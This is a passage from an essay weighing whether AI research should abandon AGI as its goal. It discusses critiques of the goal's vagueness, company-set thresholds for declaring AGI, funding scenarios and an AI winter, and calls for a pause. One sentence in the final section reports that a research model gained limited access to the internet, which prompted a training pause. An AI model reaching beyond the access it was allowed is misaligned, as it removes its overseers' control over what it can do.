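- Researchers use the promise of a general system to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. The paper calls this "generality debt".
- Most of the people whom AGI would affect, and many academic disciplines, have no say in the goal. The cost of computing makes this worse, because even leading universities have only a fraction of what the companies have.

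They recommend replacing the single general goal with many specific ones, dividing computing more evenly among different approaches, and giving outsiders a larger role in choosing what to work on.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that defining AGI better would not be enough. Morris and colleagues tried this in 2023 with levels of AGI based on how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such efforts might solve some of the problems, but they say people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one vision for the whole field, which leaves less room for other aims. They also think the term has become so loaded that a careful definition would not stop people from using it to ask for money and power.

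The complaint that AGI is vaguely defined is strong, because without an agreed definition nobody can say how many years of failure should count against AGI.

The case for dropping the goal is weaker. In the 1990s most AI researchers worked on specific problems, and their programs were useful but could not do anything else. General systems later overtook many of these programs at their own tasks, including translation. The builders of general systems had not decided in advance what each one was for, and this "debt" proved worth taking on. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that they are asking for variety, and that neural networks survived years of little support because a few people worked on something unfashionable. That is true, but it supports keeping AGI as one of the field's goals.

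If the field insists on a single aim, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI. They argue that established methods can check whether a technology meets people's needs, but those methods evaluate particular products and do not measure a whole field's progress.

If researchers followed this advice, they would be choosing goal displacement. By Lakatos's standard, that would be acceptable if the new problems were more interesting and important. The case for the proposal therefore depends on whether general intelligence is worth having, which past failures to achieve it cannot show.

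### When a company defines the finish line

Companies could also stop pursuing AGI by announcing that they have built it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft used a different threshold, $100 billion in profits. A company could pass that threshold with a popular product far less capable than a person, or build something as capable as a person and fail to make money from it.

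Fletcher and Khan point out that such a contract can reward a company for delaying the announcement or redefining the term. They also report claims that AGI is already here in some form. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested this, arguing that the company's models can match its best programmers. Elon Musk made a similar claim about OpenAI's GPT-4 in a lawsuit.

Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, prefers a test similar to Nilsson's from 2005. An AI agent passes for a particular job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call the technology "transformative" once it could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve. This is easier to check than most definitions, but as with Nilsson's test, many narrow systems could pass it collectively. After decades of disappointment, companies would be tempted to declare success with a collection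 of specialised products and drop the original goal without admitting failure.

Fletcher and Khan also ask why some projects that branched off from the leading ones succeeded while others stalled, failed or became part of a larger company. Much depends on where staff go, and the study follows those who moved to newer companies such as Thinking Machines Lab, xAI and Mistral AI. Anthropic also began this way. The pursuit of AGI can survive the failure of any one company because rivals will hire its researchers. The failure of an approach would be a greater threat, because these companies all train large neural networks on similar hardware and would all be in trouble at the same time if the method stopped improving.

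### If AGI did not come

One view is that if AI remained as useful as it is in late 2026 but stopped getting much closer to AGI, sales of narrower AI would keep the research going. The strongest evidence for this is that companies now sell the same general models they hope to develop into AGI, so when a customer pays for help with programming, some of the money goes towards the next model. Alchemists similarly sold medicines and metalworking skills, but these products did not improve the search for gold in the way that revenue from today's models pays for better ones.

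Spending could also fall a long way without destroying the field. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four large companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, when nobody thought there was an AI winter. Cutting their 2026 budgets by two-thirds would return them to roughly that level.

A second view is that profitable products would replace AGI as the goal. Many respondents to the AAAI survey saw great potential in specialised systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A drug company that wants protein structures does not need a general system. When OpenAI's revenue stopped growing, a spokesman pointed to advertising and cybersecurity as new sources of income. Both could help pay for AGI research, but they also compete with it for computing power and staff.

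Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company could spend $10 billion on computing for customers and get back $12 billion, or spend the same money on AGI research with a prize of $10 trillion. The research would be the better bet if it raised the chance of success by more than 0.12 percentage points, or about 1 in 800. That threshold is so low that it helps to explain why executives who believe in AGI are willing to spend so much. But nobody can measure such a small probability. After fifty disappointing years, one manager might put it at 1 in 800 and another at 1 in 80,000, while both could see exactly what customers were paying, so most companies would probably choose to spend the money on serving customers.

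A third view is that lost momentum would bring another AI winter. Investors have reacted quickly to disappointment so far. Landymore reports that after two months of flat revenue, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target. A company that loses more than $13 billion a quarter cannot wait long for investors to change their minds. Long computing contracts keep money flowing for a few years after enthusiasm fades, much as the ITER treaty does, but they would make a slump worse. A company that cannot cancel its orders may go bankrupt when it could otherwise have shrunk, and its suppliers would then lose a customer and cut their own spending.

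OpenAI's problems are only weak evidence that this is about to happen. Anthropic, its main rival, was growing quickly for most of the same period, so some customers may have preferred Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's growth also slowed in the third quarter, but he expected it to pick up again.

A crash would probably damage the companies more than the field. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of the researchers worked in universities or research organisations. Their jobs depend on students and public money as well as AI share prices. These researchers might gain from a crash, because bankrupt companies would sell their computers cheaply.

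The second and third views are more compatible with each other than with the first. An AI winter would remove the money for speculative work and leave the products that pay for themselves, so the companies that survived would be those with the shortest-term aims. If it were like AI's earlier slumps, AGI research would probably shrink to a few stubborn people with other sources of income, until something made the goal look reachable again.

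### Stopping out of fear

Some people want to stop because they think AGI is close. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Researchers resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn over how the companies were handling the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law.

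Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not carry out most of its "Pacing the Frontier" proposals unless its competitors do the same. A company that fears its rivals as well as its own technology has a reason to keep going even while asking for a slowdown.

The public may be more willing to stop than the companies. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64% wanted work on superhuman AI banned, or suspended until someone proved it safe. Researchers' opinions may also be shifting. In the 2025 AAAI survey, most opposed a pause, but in the 2026 survey that Sandle reported, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

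A long failure would weaken this motive, because people seldom campaign against a machine that nobody seems able to build. But a ban passed while AGI looked close could stay in force for decades. Nobody could learn from those years how hard AGI is to build, because the research would be illegal.
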